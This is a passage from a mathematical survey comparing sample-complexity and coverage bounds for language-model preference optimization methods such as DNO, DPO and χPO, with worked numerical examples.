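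The theorems of Rosset, Huang and Agarwal and their colleagues have no term for a missing target. The shorter proof of the DNO bound can supply one, at least for the squared loss with exact labels. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the smallest average of $D^2$ under the data that any policy in $\Pi$ achieves, and assume that the target's log-ratios also lie within $R_{\max}$. Then $D^2$ lies between 0 and $16R_{\max}^2$. Bernstein's inequality keeps each policy's sample average within a constant factor of its true average, apart from a term that shrinks like $1/N$, and the result is

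$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{C}{8}\left(3\varepsilon_0 + c\,\frac{R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

More data does not reduce $\varepsilon_0$, and the concentrability coefficient $C$ multiplies it. In the second row of the table, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.55 and $C$ is 2.2, so the bound never falls below 0.45, while the true squared distance is 0.08. In the first row, $\varepsilon_0$ is zero but $C$ is infinite.

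Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove bounds with explicit terms for an imperfect class, though for a different kind of error. Their *ranking error* is the probability that a model scores the losing response of a pair above the winner. The *minimizability gap* $\mathcal{M}$ is how much worse the best single model does than models chosen separately for each pair. With cyclic preferences over three responses, choosing separately gives a ranking error of 1/3. Any single ranking gets one pair backwards, which raises the error to 4/9, so the gap is 1/9.

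For a model $h$, a decreasing loss $\Phi$ and a required score margin $\gamma$ between winner and loser, their bound reads

$$\mathcal{R}(h)-\mathcal{R}^*+\mathcal{M} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\Phi(-\gamma)}\Big[\mathcal{R}_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\Phi_\gamma}+\mathcal{M}_{\Phi_\gamma}\Big] + \mathcal{A}_\gamma.$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the ranking error, $\mathcal{R}_{\Phi_\gamma}$ is the average training loss with the margin, and stars mark the best values in the class. The last term, $\mathcal{A}_\gamma$, is the penalty for requiring a margin. They show that it can vanish for labels without noise, but ordinary preference data are noisy. For a single pair with a 73% preference, the logistic loss and a margin of 1, $\mathcal{A}_\gamma$ is 0.52. The excess ranking error on that pair can be at most 0.46, so the bound is vacuous. Larger margins lower $\mathcal{A}_\gamma$, but only towards 0.27.

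### What $R_{\max}$ limits

Boundedness limits how much one round can change the probability of any response. This limit is tight for long responses because small changes per token add up. If 500 tokens each become 1% more likely, the log-ratio is about 5.

Rosset and colleagues call the assumption somewhat unconventional and defend it by saying the log-ratio is "directly measurable and controllable in practice". Anyone with both models can compute it for a given response, but the assumption covers every possible response, so the largest value in a sample is only a lower bound on $R_{\max}$.

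Clipping also gives only partial control. Huang and colleagues *clip* the fitted reward differences by replacing any value outside a fixed interval with the nearest endpoint before computing the loss. This bounds the input to the loss, but not the policy. Once a pair passes the limit, its gradient is zero, and updates from other pairs can push its log-ratio further out. The cleaner alternative in theory is to remove every policy that exceeds the limit from the class, which they consider difficult in practice.

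In DNO, $R_{\max}$ never needs to exceed $1/\eta$, which we can show by deleting policies. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target satisfies $|h_{\pi^*}|\le 1$ on every pair, and we can remove every policy that breaks this limit without losing the target. For each remaining policy, the log-ratios of any two responses differ by at most $1/\eta$. The log-ratios can't all be positive or all be negative, because both distributions in the ratio sum to 1, so every log-ratio lies within $\pm 1/\eta$.

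$R_{\max}$ also can't be much smaller. The target's log-ratio is $r_t/\eta - \log Z$, and its range over responses is the range of the win rates divided by $\eta$. The average win rate under $\pi_t$ is 1/2, so by Jensen's inequality $\log Z$ is at least $1/(2\eta)$. A gibberish response with a win rate near zero then has a log-ratio of about $-1/(2\eta)$ or lower. Realizability therefore requires $R_{\max}$ to be at least about $1/(2\eta)$, which doubles the earlier estimate. The sensible range for $R_{\max}$ is 5 to 10 at $\eta=0.1$ and 50 to 100 at $\eta=0.01$. $R_{\max}$ is therefore hardly a separate parameter, and the factor $R_{\max}^2$ in the theorem amounts to $1/\eta^2$.

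The problem gets worse over several rounds if they share one class, because the formal assumption compares every policy in $\Pi$ with every possible $\pi_t$. The log-probability of gibberish falls by another $1/(2\eta)$ in each round, so after six rounds at $\eta=0.1$ it has fallen by about 30. This is another reason to give each round its own class.

Small $\eta$ worsens the bound more through coverage than through $R_{\max}^2$. In one exact update, the probability of a response with a win rate near 1 can grow by a factor of up to $e^{1/(2\eta)}$. Halving $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this factor from 148 to 22,000 but only quadruples $R_{\max}^2$. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, learning a reward-maximizing policy under the Bradley-Terry model takes a number of samples that is exponential in the inverse temperature (here $1/\eta$) and roughly equal to the target's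 coverage coefficient.

Boundedness limits the concentrability coefficient. If both responses come from $\pi_t$, no density ratio exceeds $e^{R_{\max}}$, so $C$ is at most $e^{2R_{\max}}$. For $R_{\max}=5$ this limit is about 22,000, which is too large to be useful. Huang and colleagues discuss the same overlap between boundedness and coverage in their analysis, where a bound on fitted rewards limits the density ratios of every policy in the class and so might seem to assume good coverage. They answer that the χPO target satisfies the bound anyway. This defense fails for DPO's target, because a class that contains it can't keep all density ratios far below $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the true rewards.

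### Linear and exponential dependence on the reward range

Some error bounds grow polynomially with the range of rewards and others exponentially, but the reason is hard to see because papers use $R_{\max}$ for different quantities. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use $R_{\max}$ for the range of the true rewards, as do Huang and colleagues. In the DNO paper, $R_{\max}$ is a bound on log-ratios, and the range of the rewards is 1.

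| Analysis | Symbol | Quantity it limits | Effect on the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | $R_{\max}$ | Log-ratios of policies in the class | $R_{\max}^2$ |
| Huang and colleagues | $V_{\max}$ | Differences between fitted rewards | $V_{\max}^2$ |
| Huang and colleagues | $R_{\max}$ | True rewards | $e^{4R_{\max}}$ |
| Chen and colleagues | $R_{\max}$ | True rewards | $R_{\max}^7$ |

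The exponential comes from inverting the logistic function. Converting an error in probability into an error in reward multiplies it by the reciprocal of the function's slope. This factor is 4 at a reward difference of 0 and about 150 at a difference of 5.

A large *fitted* difference is much less harmful than a large true one. If the true difference is 1 and the fitted one is 10, the error in reward is 33 times the error in probability. If the true difference is 9 and the fitted one is still 10, the ratio is 12,800, because both values lie where the sigmoid is nearly flat. In DNO the true difference never exceeds 1, so the conversion factor grows only linearly with $\eta R_{\max}$.

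Huang and colleagues describe exponential dependence as "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and say that all prior work, including DNO, has it. Chen and colleagues also list DNO among the affected methods. Both are wrong about the DNO theorem, where the exponential is the constant $1+e\approx 3.7$. With exact labels, the shorter proof doesn't invert the logistic function.

The remark is more accurate for the DNO algorithm that Rosset and colleagues actually ran. That algorithm labels every winner with a 1, so the analysis has to scale its rewards up by some $c$, which turns the 3.7 into $1+e^c$. To reach a label of 0.993, $c$ times the win-rate gap must equal 5. For the widest possible gap, 1, $c$ is 5 and the factor is 149. For a gap of 0.5, $c$ is 10 and the factor is 22,000. The sample size in the bound grows with the square of this factor, so compared with a factor of 3.7,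 it is about 1,600 times as large in the first case and 35 million times as large in the second. Rosset and colleagues train only on pairs with a wide margin so that $c$ can stay moderate.

Whether the exponential is intrinsic depends on which responses the learner compares. To estimate a reward gap of 10 from hard labels with a standard error of 1, direct comparisons would take about 22,000 labels, since the weaker response almost never wins. If nine intermediate responses are available, each one point better than the last, the learner can estimate ten gaps of 1 and add them up. Each gap needs about 51 labels, for a total of 509. For a gap of 5, the same method saves little, needing 127 labels instead of 150.

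SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, climbs such a ladder without knowing the rungs in advance. It runs for about $R_{\max}$ intervals. Within an interval, one response in each pair comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed sampler, and the policy that results becomes the sampler for the next interval. A poor sampler still lets the learner find a policy better than the sampler by a constant amount, so after enough intervals the comparisons are between near-equals. The number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward is of order

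$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of reward functions and $d$ is the number of features in an assumed linear model of the preference probabilities.

At $R_{\max}=5$, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, compared with 485 million for $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Both are probably loose, since the slope of the logistic function accounts for a factor of only 150. The result refutes the conjecture that exponential dependence is unavoidable for online learners. It helps little with a fixed dataset, because the learner can't request the intermediate comparisons.

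Agarwal and colleagues have an exponential of a different origin. Their theorem bounds the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$ by

$$\big(1+\sqrt{C}\big)\,s+\tfrac12\,C\,e^{\mathfrak{R}}\,s^2, \qquad s=\sqrt{\epsilon/c_\mu},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the excess loss, $c_\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss, $C$ is their coverage constant for the target and $\mathfrak{R}$ is four times the largest log-probability in absolute value. For the logistic loss, $c_\mu$ shrinks exponentially as $\mathfrak{R}$ grows. For the squared loss it is constant, but $e^{\mathfrak{R}}$ remains. It arises when the proof compares the normalizing constants of the two policies, since those are averages of exponentials.

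This second exponential is enormous. Among $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible responses, at least one has probability $1/|\mathcal{Y}|$ or less, so $e^{\mathfrak{R}}$ is at least $|\mathcal{Y}|^4$. The DNO argument avoids it. The average of $D$ under $\pi^*\times\hat\pi$ is the sum of the two KL divergences between the policies, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)\big)^2.$$

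The DNO bound therefore controls KL as well as total variation, with only $R_{\max}^2$ in the numerator. Agarwal and colleagues' bound has a factor of $e^{\mathfrak{R}}$ because they assume coverage of the target alone, whereas the DNO coefficient also covers the learned policy's responses.

### The size of the policy class

Rosset and colleagues state their theorem for a finite class and remark that similar results hold for infinite classes. Huang and colleagues call the extension trivial.

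For an infinite class, a covering number replaces $|\Pi|$. Suppose a policy's scores are a weighted sum of $d$ features, where the weight vector has length at most $W$ and each feature vector has length at most 1. Then $(1+2W/\alpha)^d$ representatives are enough to match every policy's scores to within $\alpha$. For $W=5$ and $\alpha=0.001$, each feature adds about 9.2 to the logarithm, so a thousand features give about 9,200, compared with 103 in the worked example for the DNO theorem. The representative nearest to $\hat\pi$ no longer fits the labels exactly, but its misfit is of order $\alpha$, and the proof can treat it like $\varepsilon_0$.

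Agarwal and colleagues write the excess loss as a general term that typically scales like $\sqrt{B d_\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, $B$ limits the loss and $d_\pi$ can be $\log|\Pi|$, the logarithm of a covering number or another measure of complexity. This generality can lead to a slower rate. Their KL bound contains the square root of the term, so halving the bound can take up to 16 times as many pairs, whereas halving the DNO bound on distance takes four times as many. An analysis that used realizability and curvature at this step could obtain the faster rate.

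One can also treat regularization and early stopping as ways of choosing a smaller class. Gradient descent that stops early stays within some distance of its starting point, so the effective class is a ball around the initial parameters. A smaller ball lowers the complexity term $\log|\Pi|$, but realizability then requires the target to lie inside that ball, and a small $\eta$ moves the target further away. In the misspecification bound, shrinking the ball may therefore increase $\varepsilon_0$.

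Mohri and Zhong prove a negative result for neural networks that seems to threaten the whole approach. They call a class *equicontinuous* if, for any $\epsilon>0$, there is a pair of responses that every model in the class scores within $\epsilon$ of each other, which they note is weaker than the usual definition. For such classes, a small excess training loss guarantees nothing about the ranking error. The proof uses a single pair whose second response always wins. A model that gives both responses the same score has almost the lowest loss the class can achieve, but its ranking error is 100% because ties count in favor of the first response.

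This doesn't contradict the DNO theorem, because the class in the proof is badly misspecified. The preference is certain, but no model in the class assigns it a probability much above one half. The minimizability gap is zero despite this misspecification, because it is defined using only models in the class. If the class contained the true Bradley-Terry rewards, two responses with nearly equal scores would each be preferred with probability near one half, and ranking them wrongly would barely affect total variation.

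The application to language models is doubtful for another reason. If prompts and responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs. Equicontinuity would then require some pair that every model ties exactly, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that for each pair and each possible winner, some model ranks the pair correctly.

Mohri and Zhong also prove a positive result for finite data. If the labels have no noise or contradictions, the class can rank every pair correctly, and scores can be multiplied by any positive number, then minimizing DPO's loss gives zero ranking error. The proof multiplies the scores by ever larger factors, which sends the log-ratio differences to infinity, so it is incompatible with any finite $R_{\max}$.

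## Guarantees that need coverage of only one policy

The concentrability coefficient in the DNO theorem averages over the learned policy's responses as well as the target's, so the bound weakens when the learned policy shifts towards responses that the data barely cover. Several other theorems require the data to cover only one policy, usually the target. These theorems bound different quantities, so their rates are hard to compare until those quantities are put on a common scale.

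### Converting between distance and reward

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. The argument given earlier for win rates applies to any such reward, so

$$|J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\big].$$

The DNO theorem bounds the average *squared* distance by a multiple of $1/N$, so it bounds the loss in reward by a multiple of $1/\sqrt N$. A small loss in reward does not imply a small distance, because two different responses can have the same reward. A policy that always gives one of them then earns the same reward as a policy that always gives the other, although the distance between the policies is 1.

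Some theorems bound the *regularized* reward, $J_\eta(\pi) = J(\pi)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. By the identity that produced the target policy, a learned policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{J_\eta(\pi^*)-J_\eta(\hat\pi)}{2\eta}.$$

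At $\eta=0.1$, a shortfall of 0.001 means a KL divergence of 0.01 and a typical distance of at most 0.07. Halving that distance requires reducing the shortfall to a quarter of its value. A $1/N$ rate for the regularized shortfall is therefore no faster than a $1/\sqrt N$ rate for the distance, since both require four times as many pairs to halve the distance.

The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Suppose the target gives two responses probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the learned policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$ is 0.69 and $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$ is 2.8. If the target's probability for the rare response is instead one in a million, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$ is still 0.69, but $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$ rises to 6.2. A bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$ therefore protects less than a bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$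 against a learned policy that gives responses the target almost never gives.

### How χPO penalizes poorly covered responses

χPO, from Huang and colleagues, is DPO with a different *link function*, the function that converts a probability ratio into a reward. DPO uses $\log z$. χPO uses $\phi(z)=z+\log z$, so its loss on a pair with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

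The clipping keeps the bracket within $\pm 2R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true rewards.

The new link is the derivative of $\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$, the function that defines the sum of half the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence. Penalizing that sum leads to the reward formula given earlier, just as the KL penalty leads to the logarithm in DPO. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can assign some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the reward formula does not hold for those responses. Adding the KL term keeps every probability positive. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee with any positive fraction of the KL term.

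The slope of χPO's link function is at least 1 everywhere, while the slope of DPO's logarithmic link shrinks as the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's grows. An overestimated reward can therefore inflate a response's probability far more under DPO than under χPO.

Why should the penalty be chi-squared in particular? Let $\hat r$ be the reward implied by the learned policy, and let $s^2$ be the variance of the error $\hat r-r$ when responses come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This is half the average squared error in fitted reward differences, which is what the regression makes small. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the fitted reward misjudges the advantage of any policy $\pi$ over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by at most

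$$s\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Equality holds when the error is proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the errors. A small KL does not guarantee a small chi-squared. In the earlier example, where a response's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, KL is about 3, but chi-squared is about 250, which allows an error of about $16s$.

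The rest of the proof is short. For any numbers, $s\sqrt{\chi^2}\le\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2+s^2/(2\beta)$. The chi-squared penalty therefore cancels whatever the learned policy could have gained from an overestimated reward, except for $s^2/(2\beta)$. Huang and colleagues also show that $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized objective under its own implied reward $\hat r$, so no comparison policy $\pi$ scores higher on it. Together these facts give

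$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; s\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} + \beta\Big[\tfrac12\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The chi-squared divergence of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ no longer appears in the bound. For DPO, no term cancels this divergence, so the same argument gives a bound that depends on the coverage of $\hat\pi$.

### The theorem and the choice of β

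Let $C^\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the average density ratio of a policy $\pi$. Assume Bradley-Terry preferences, pairs drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a class $\Pi$ that contains the χPO target, and fitted reward differences no larger than $V_{\max}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Huang and colleagues guarantee for every comparison policy $\pi$ at once that

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \beta\,C^{\pi} \;+\; \frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta N}.$$

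The square-root term comes from estimation error. The term $\beta C^\pi$ is the bias from the penalty, which constrains the policy even when the fitted reward is correct. The last term is overoptimization, the loss from optimizing an inaccurate reward. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the bias but increases overoptimization. The square-root term never exceeds the average of the other two, so the tradeoff between those two determines the bound.

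With $s=V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N}$ as before, the best choice is $\beta=s/\sqrt{C^\pi}$, which makes the whole bound $3s\sqrt{C^\pi}$. A trainer who doesn't know $C^\pi$ can set $\beta=s$, but the bound then grows like $C^\pi$ instead of $\sqrt{C^\pi}$. With $s=0.01$ and $C^\pi=100$, the tuned bound is 0.3 and the untuned bound is 1.11, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policy class comes from a class of reward functions, a single value of $\beta$ gives the tuned rate against all comparison policies. They know of no way to find that value from data.

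For a language model, a comparison policy that always gives one particular long response has such a large $C^\pi$ that the theorem guarantees nothing useful. A less demanding comparison policy draws 16 responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and keeps the one with the highest true reward. This raises no response's probability more than 16-fold, so $C^\pi\le16$. Given enough data, χPO performs nearly as well as this policy without access to the true reward. And since $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has a coefficient of 1, a well-tuned χPO can't end up much worse than the model it started from.

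Like every density ratio, the coefficient doesn't account for similarities between responses. Some earlier pessimistic methods have guarantees that use these similarities, but Huang and colleagues say their technique appears unable to provide such guarantees. Their result is also limited to Bradley-Terry rewards, since they prove that covering a single policy is not enough for general preferences.

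### Why no β gives DPO the same guarantee

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The *safe* response has reward 1/2 and makes up half the data. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2N)$ each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. A *filler* response with reward 0 makes up the rest. The learner knows all this except which rare response is the good one. In about 14% of datasets of $N$ pairs, neither rare response appears, so the learner can't tell from the data which one is good and may well guess wrong.

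The learner should then choose the safe response. DPO gives the rare, wrongly favored response $e^{1/(2\beta)}/N$ times the probability of the safe one. When $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log N)$, that factor exceeds 1, so the policy chooses the rare response more often than the safe one and loses at least about 1/4 in reward. Training then also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the preferred ones, because that probability moves to the rare response.

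A larger $\beta$ avoids this. At $\beta=1/\log N$ the loss on this prompt is only about $1/\sqrt N$, so the example by itself does not condemn DPO. Huang and colleagues rule out the remaining values with a more elaborate construction, and a second prompt conveys the idea. Give it two equally common responses whose rewards differ by $0.64/\log N$, and let the learner know both rewards exactly. A large $\beta$ now makes DPO too timid to choose the better one. Here are the losses for $N=10{,}000$ pairs per prompt, when neither rare response appears and the learner guesses wrong:

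| Method | $\beta$ | Reward lost on the first prompt | Reward lost on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.0001 |
| DPO | 0.054 | 0.250 | 0.015 |
| DPO | 0.109 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.189 | 0.034 |
| χPO | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

With its best $\beta$, around 0.10, DPO loses an average of 0.017 over the two prompts, about 20 times as much as χPO. This ratio grows with more data because DPO's loss can't fall faster than $1/\log N$, which halves only when $N$ is squared, while χPO's falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. Huang and colleagues show that a common remedy, adding a supervised loss on the reference model's responses, also fails on their construction, and that the existing guarantees for it rely on a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy.

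### Coverage of the target without pessimism

Agarwal and colleagues keep the ordinary regression and assume coverage of only the target policy. Their theorem bounds $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$. First, the proof shows that if the loss is sufficiently curved, an excess loss of $\epsilon$ limits the variance of the log-probability error under the data to $\epsilon/c_\mu$, where $c_\mu$ measures the curvature. Second, coverage with constant $C$ limits the average squared error under the target to $C\epsilon/c_\mu$. Third, the proof converts this bound on squared error into a bound on KL.

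That last step gives away more than it has to. Let $e$ be the error in log-probability, centered under the data. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e]+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\exp(e)\big].$$

Agarwal and colleagues bound the two parts separately, and each contributes a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. But to first order the logarithm equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e]$, so the parts cancel. Their own inequality for the exponential then leaves only

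$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \frac{e^{\mathfrak R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\,\epsilon}{c_\mu},$$

where $\mathfrak R$ is again the constant set by the largest log-probability. The square roots in the printed theorem are unnecessary. If $\epsilon$ falls like $1/\sqrt N$, halving this bound takes 4 times as many pairs, not 16.

The exponential is harder to remove. In the earlier example, the target has probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. If the data come from the target itself, $C=1$, and the learned policy that gives each response probability 0.5 has an average squared error of only 0.048 under the target. If the rare response instead has probability one in a million, the squared error falls to 0.0002, yet the KL divergence is 0.69 in both cases. No bound that depends only on $C$ and the squared error can be right about both, so some other quantity in the bound must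 grow as the target's smallest probabilities shrink. Training could plausibly produce such a policy, because even when the rare response has probability 0.001, a batch of 100 pairs has an 82% chance of never comparing the two responses. The DNO coefficient in that case is 250, since the learned policy gives the rare response half the time. Without pessimism, a bound that assumes coverage of the target alone therefore still depends on another constant that can be large.

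**Loss curvature.** The theorem gives better guarantees for losses that stay curved, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the squared loss instead of DPO's logistic loss, whose $c_\mu$ degrades exponentially with the range of the log-ratios. Their assumption is milder than this exponential dependence suggests, because it concerns the expected loss around the optimum. The exponential degradation applies only to preferences that are nearly certain, as it does when inverting the logistic function.

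The losses also differ on near-certain preferences. For a pair with preference probability $p$, the squared loss on labels of $+1$ and $-1$ is minimized at a difference of $2p-1$, which always lies between $-1$ and 1. The logistic loss is minimized at $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is unbounded, and a pair with a single recorded winner is indistinguishable from a certain preference. In Agarwal and colleagues' training runs, average log-ratio differences reached about 73 with the logistic loss and about 5 with the squared loss. These values give $e^{\mathfrak R}$ of about $10^{32}$ and $10^2$ in the theorem, and they are batch averages, which understate the maximum that the theorem needs. The theorem therefore correctly favors the squared loss, but neither figure supports a useful guarantee.

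In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues relax the main theorem's assumption of exact realizability. If some policy in the class comes within $\epsilon'$ of the lowest possible expected loss on every pair, the bound still holds with $\epsilon+2\epsilon'$ in place of $\epsilon$ and a larger constant. For the cyclic preferences described earlier, every policy exceeds the lowest possible logistic loss by at least 0.057 on some pair, and more data does not reduce this gap. The relaxed version also needs curvature over the whole range of differences instead of only around the optimum, so the logistic loss no longer benefits from the milder curvature assumption.

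### A single-policy bound for the regularized reward

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines pessimism with the KL-regularized objective. In the main result, the learner sees a noisy reward for each response instead of a comparison, and the paper extends the results to Bradley-Terry pairs. The algorithm fits a reward function $\bar g$ by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty allowance to get $\hat g$, and returns the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat g/\eta}$.

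The allowance depends on how well the data determine the reward of each individual response. For a class $\mathcal G$ of reward functions, define

$$D^2(x,y) = \sup_{g,h\in\mathcal G}\frac{\big(g(x,y)-h(x,y)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(g-h)^2\big]}.$$

If this is small, two functions that agree on the data must nearly agree on $y$. The single-policy coefficient $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the average of $D^2(x,y)$ over the target's responses. In the notation used here, where $\eta$ is the weight on KL (Zhao and colleagues write $\eta$ for its reciprocal), the regularized shortfall is at most $\epsilon$ after a number of samples of order

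$$\frac{D^2_{\pi^*}\log|\mathcal G|}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

up to logarithmic factors, once $\epsilon$ is small enough. A covering number stands in for $|\mathcal G|$ when the class is infinite.

Earlier analyses got this $1/\epsilon$ only by assuming coverage of all policies. With coverage of one policy, they got $1/\epsilon^2$. The usual argument for pessimism cancels the KL terms against each other and leaves the average error $g^*-\hat g$ under the target, where $g^*$ is the true reward. This average falls like $1/\sqrt N$. Zhao and colleagues keep the curvature of KL, which makes the shortfall a multiple of the *squared* error. This squared error is averaged over a policy between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$, whose coverage is not assumed. But pessimism keeps $\hat g$ from exceeding $g^*$ (with high probability), so moving from $\pi^*$ towards $\hat\pi$ shifts probability away from the responses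 with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under $\pi^*$, and coverage of $\pi^*$ suffices.

Converting from regularized reward turns the result into a bound of order $D^2_{\pi^*}\log|\mathcal G|/(\eta^2N)$ on the average squared total variation distance. The sensible range for $R_{\max}$ in the DNO theorem is around $1/\eta$, so this is the DNO bound with a coefficient that does not involve the learned policy.

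The new coefficient isn't always smaller, though. For unrelated responses to a single prompt, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the sum of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ over all responses. In the earlier example with target $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$ and data $(0.5,0.49,0.01)$, it is 11.8. When the data come from the target, it is 3, the number of responses. For a linear class with $d$ features, it is $d$ even when the data come from the target, and $\log|\mathcal G|$ is also of order $d$. The coefficient is this large because the allowance has to be valid for each response separately. For neural networks, the allowance can be computed only heuristically.

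The lower bound shows that some coverage factor has to multiply the rate. For any algorithm and any $C^*$ between 2 and $e^{1/(4\eta)}$, Zhao and colleagues construct a problem in which the maximum density ratio of the target is at most $C^*$ and the algorithm needs at least order

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\eta\,\epsilon},\,\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right\}C^*\log|\mathcal G|$$

samples when $\epsilon$ is small. Previous results had shown that $C^*$ samples are necessary, and separately that $\log|\mathcal G|/(\eta\epsilon)$ are, but not their product. The product is plausible, because if a response makes up $1/C^*$ of the data, only that share of the samples carries information about its reward. At $\eta=0.1$ the construction reaches only $C^*=12$, and at $\eta=0.05$ it reaches 148. Upper and lower bounds nearly match, but not quite, because one contains $D^2_{\pi^*}$ and the other the density ratio,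 and neither controls the other up to a constant.

### When the coverage factor disappears

A different penalty removes the factor. A function $f$ is *$\alpha$-strongly convex* if its slope increases at a rate of at least $\alpha$ everywhere. KL uses $f(z)=z\log z$, whose slope increases at the rate $1/z$. This rate approaches zero as the ratio $z$ grows, so $f$ isn't strongly convex when ratios are unbounded. Half the chi-squared divergence uses $f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2$, which is strongly convex with $\alpha=1$. For strongly convex penalties, Zhao and colleagues prove that plain least squares, with no pessimism, reaches a regularized shortfall of $\epsilon$ after order $\log|\mathcal G|/(\alpha\eta\epsilon)$ samples, and that no algorithm can do better in general.

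The χPO link lets one see why, and gives a total-variation bound as well. Let $d=\hat\pi-\pi^*$ be the difference between the learned policy and the χPO target for one prompt, and $e=\hat r-r$ the error in reward. Because the link has a slope of at least 1,

$$\sum_y d(y)\,e(y) = \beta\sum_y d(y)\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)-\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)\right] \;\ge\; \beta\sum_y\frac{d(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

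By Cauchy-Schwarz, the left side is at most $s$ times the square root of the sum on the right. That square root is therefore at most $s/\beta$. It is also at least $2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)^2 \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{4\beta^2}.$$

The only error in this bound is measured on the data distribution, so the bound needs no change of measure and therefore no concentrability coefficient. The same argument fails for DPO exactly where the learned policy has raised a probability far above the reference, because the logarithm is nearly flat there.

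Coverage still matters for plain reward. The penalty keeps both the target and the learned policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so they are easy to compare, but the target may be a poor policy. The loss in plain reward relative to another policy $\pi$ is at most the regularized shortfall plus the penalty on $\pi$. The shortfall is of order $\log|\mathcal G|/(\beta N)$ and the penalty is of order $\beta C^\pi$. The best $\beta$ balances the two, which makes their sum of order $\sqrt{C^\pi\log|\mathcal G|/N}$. This is the rate of the χPO theorem, and it again depends on the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$.

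### Other routes to single-policy coverage

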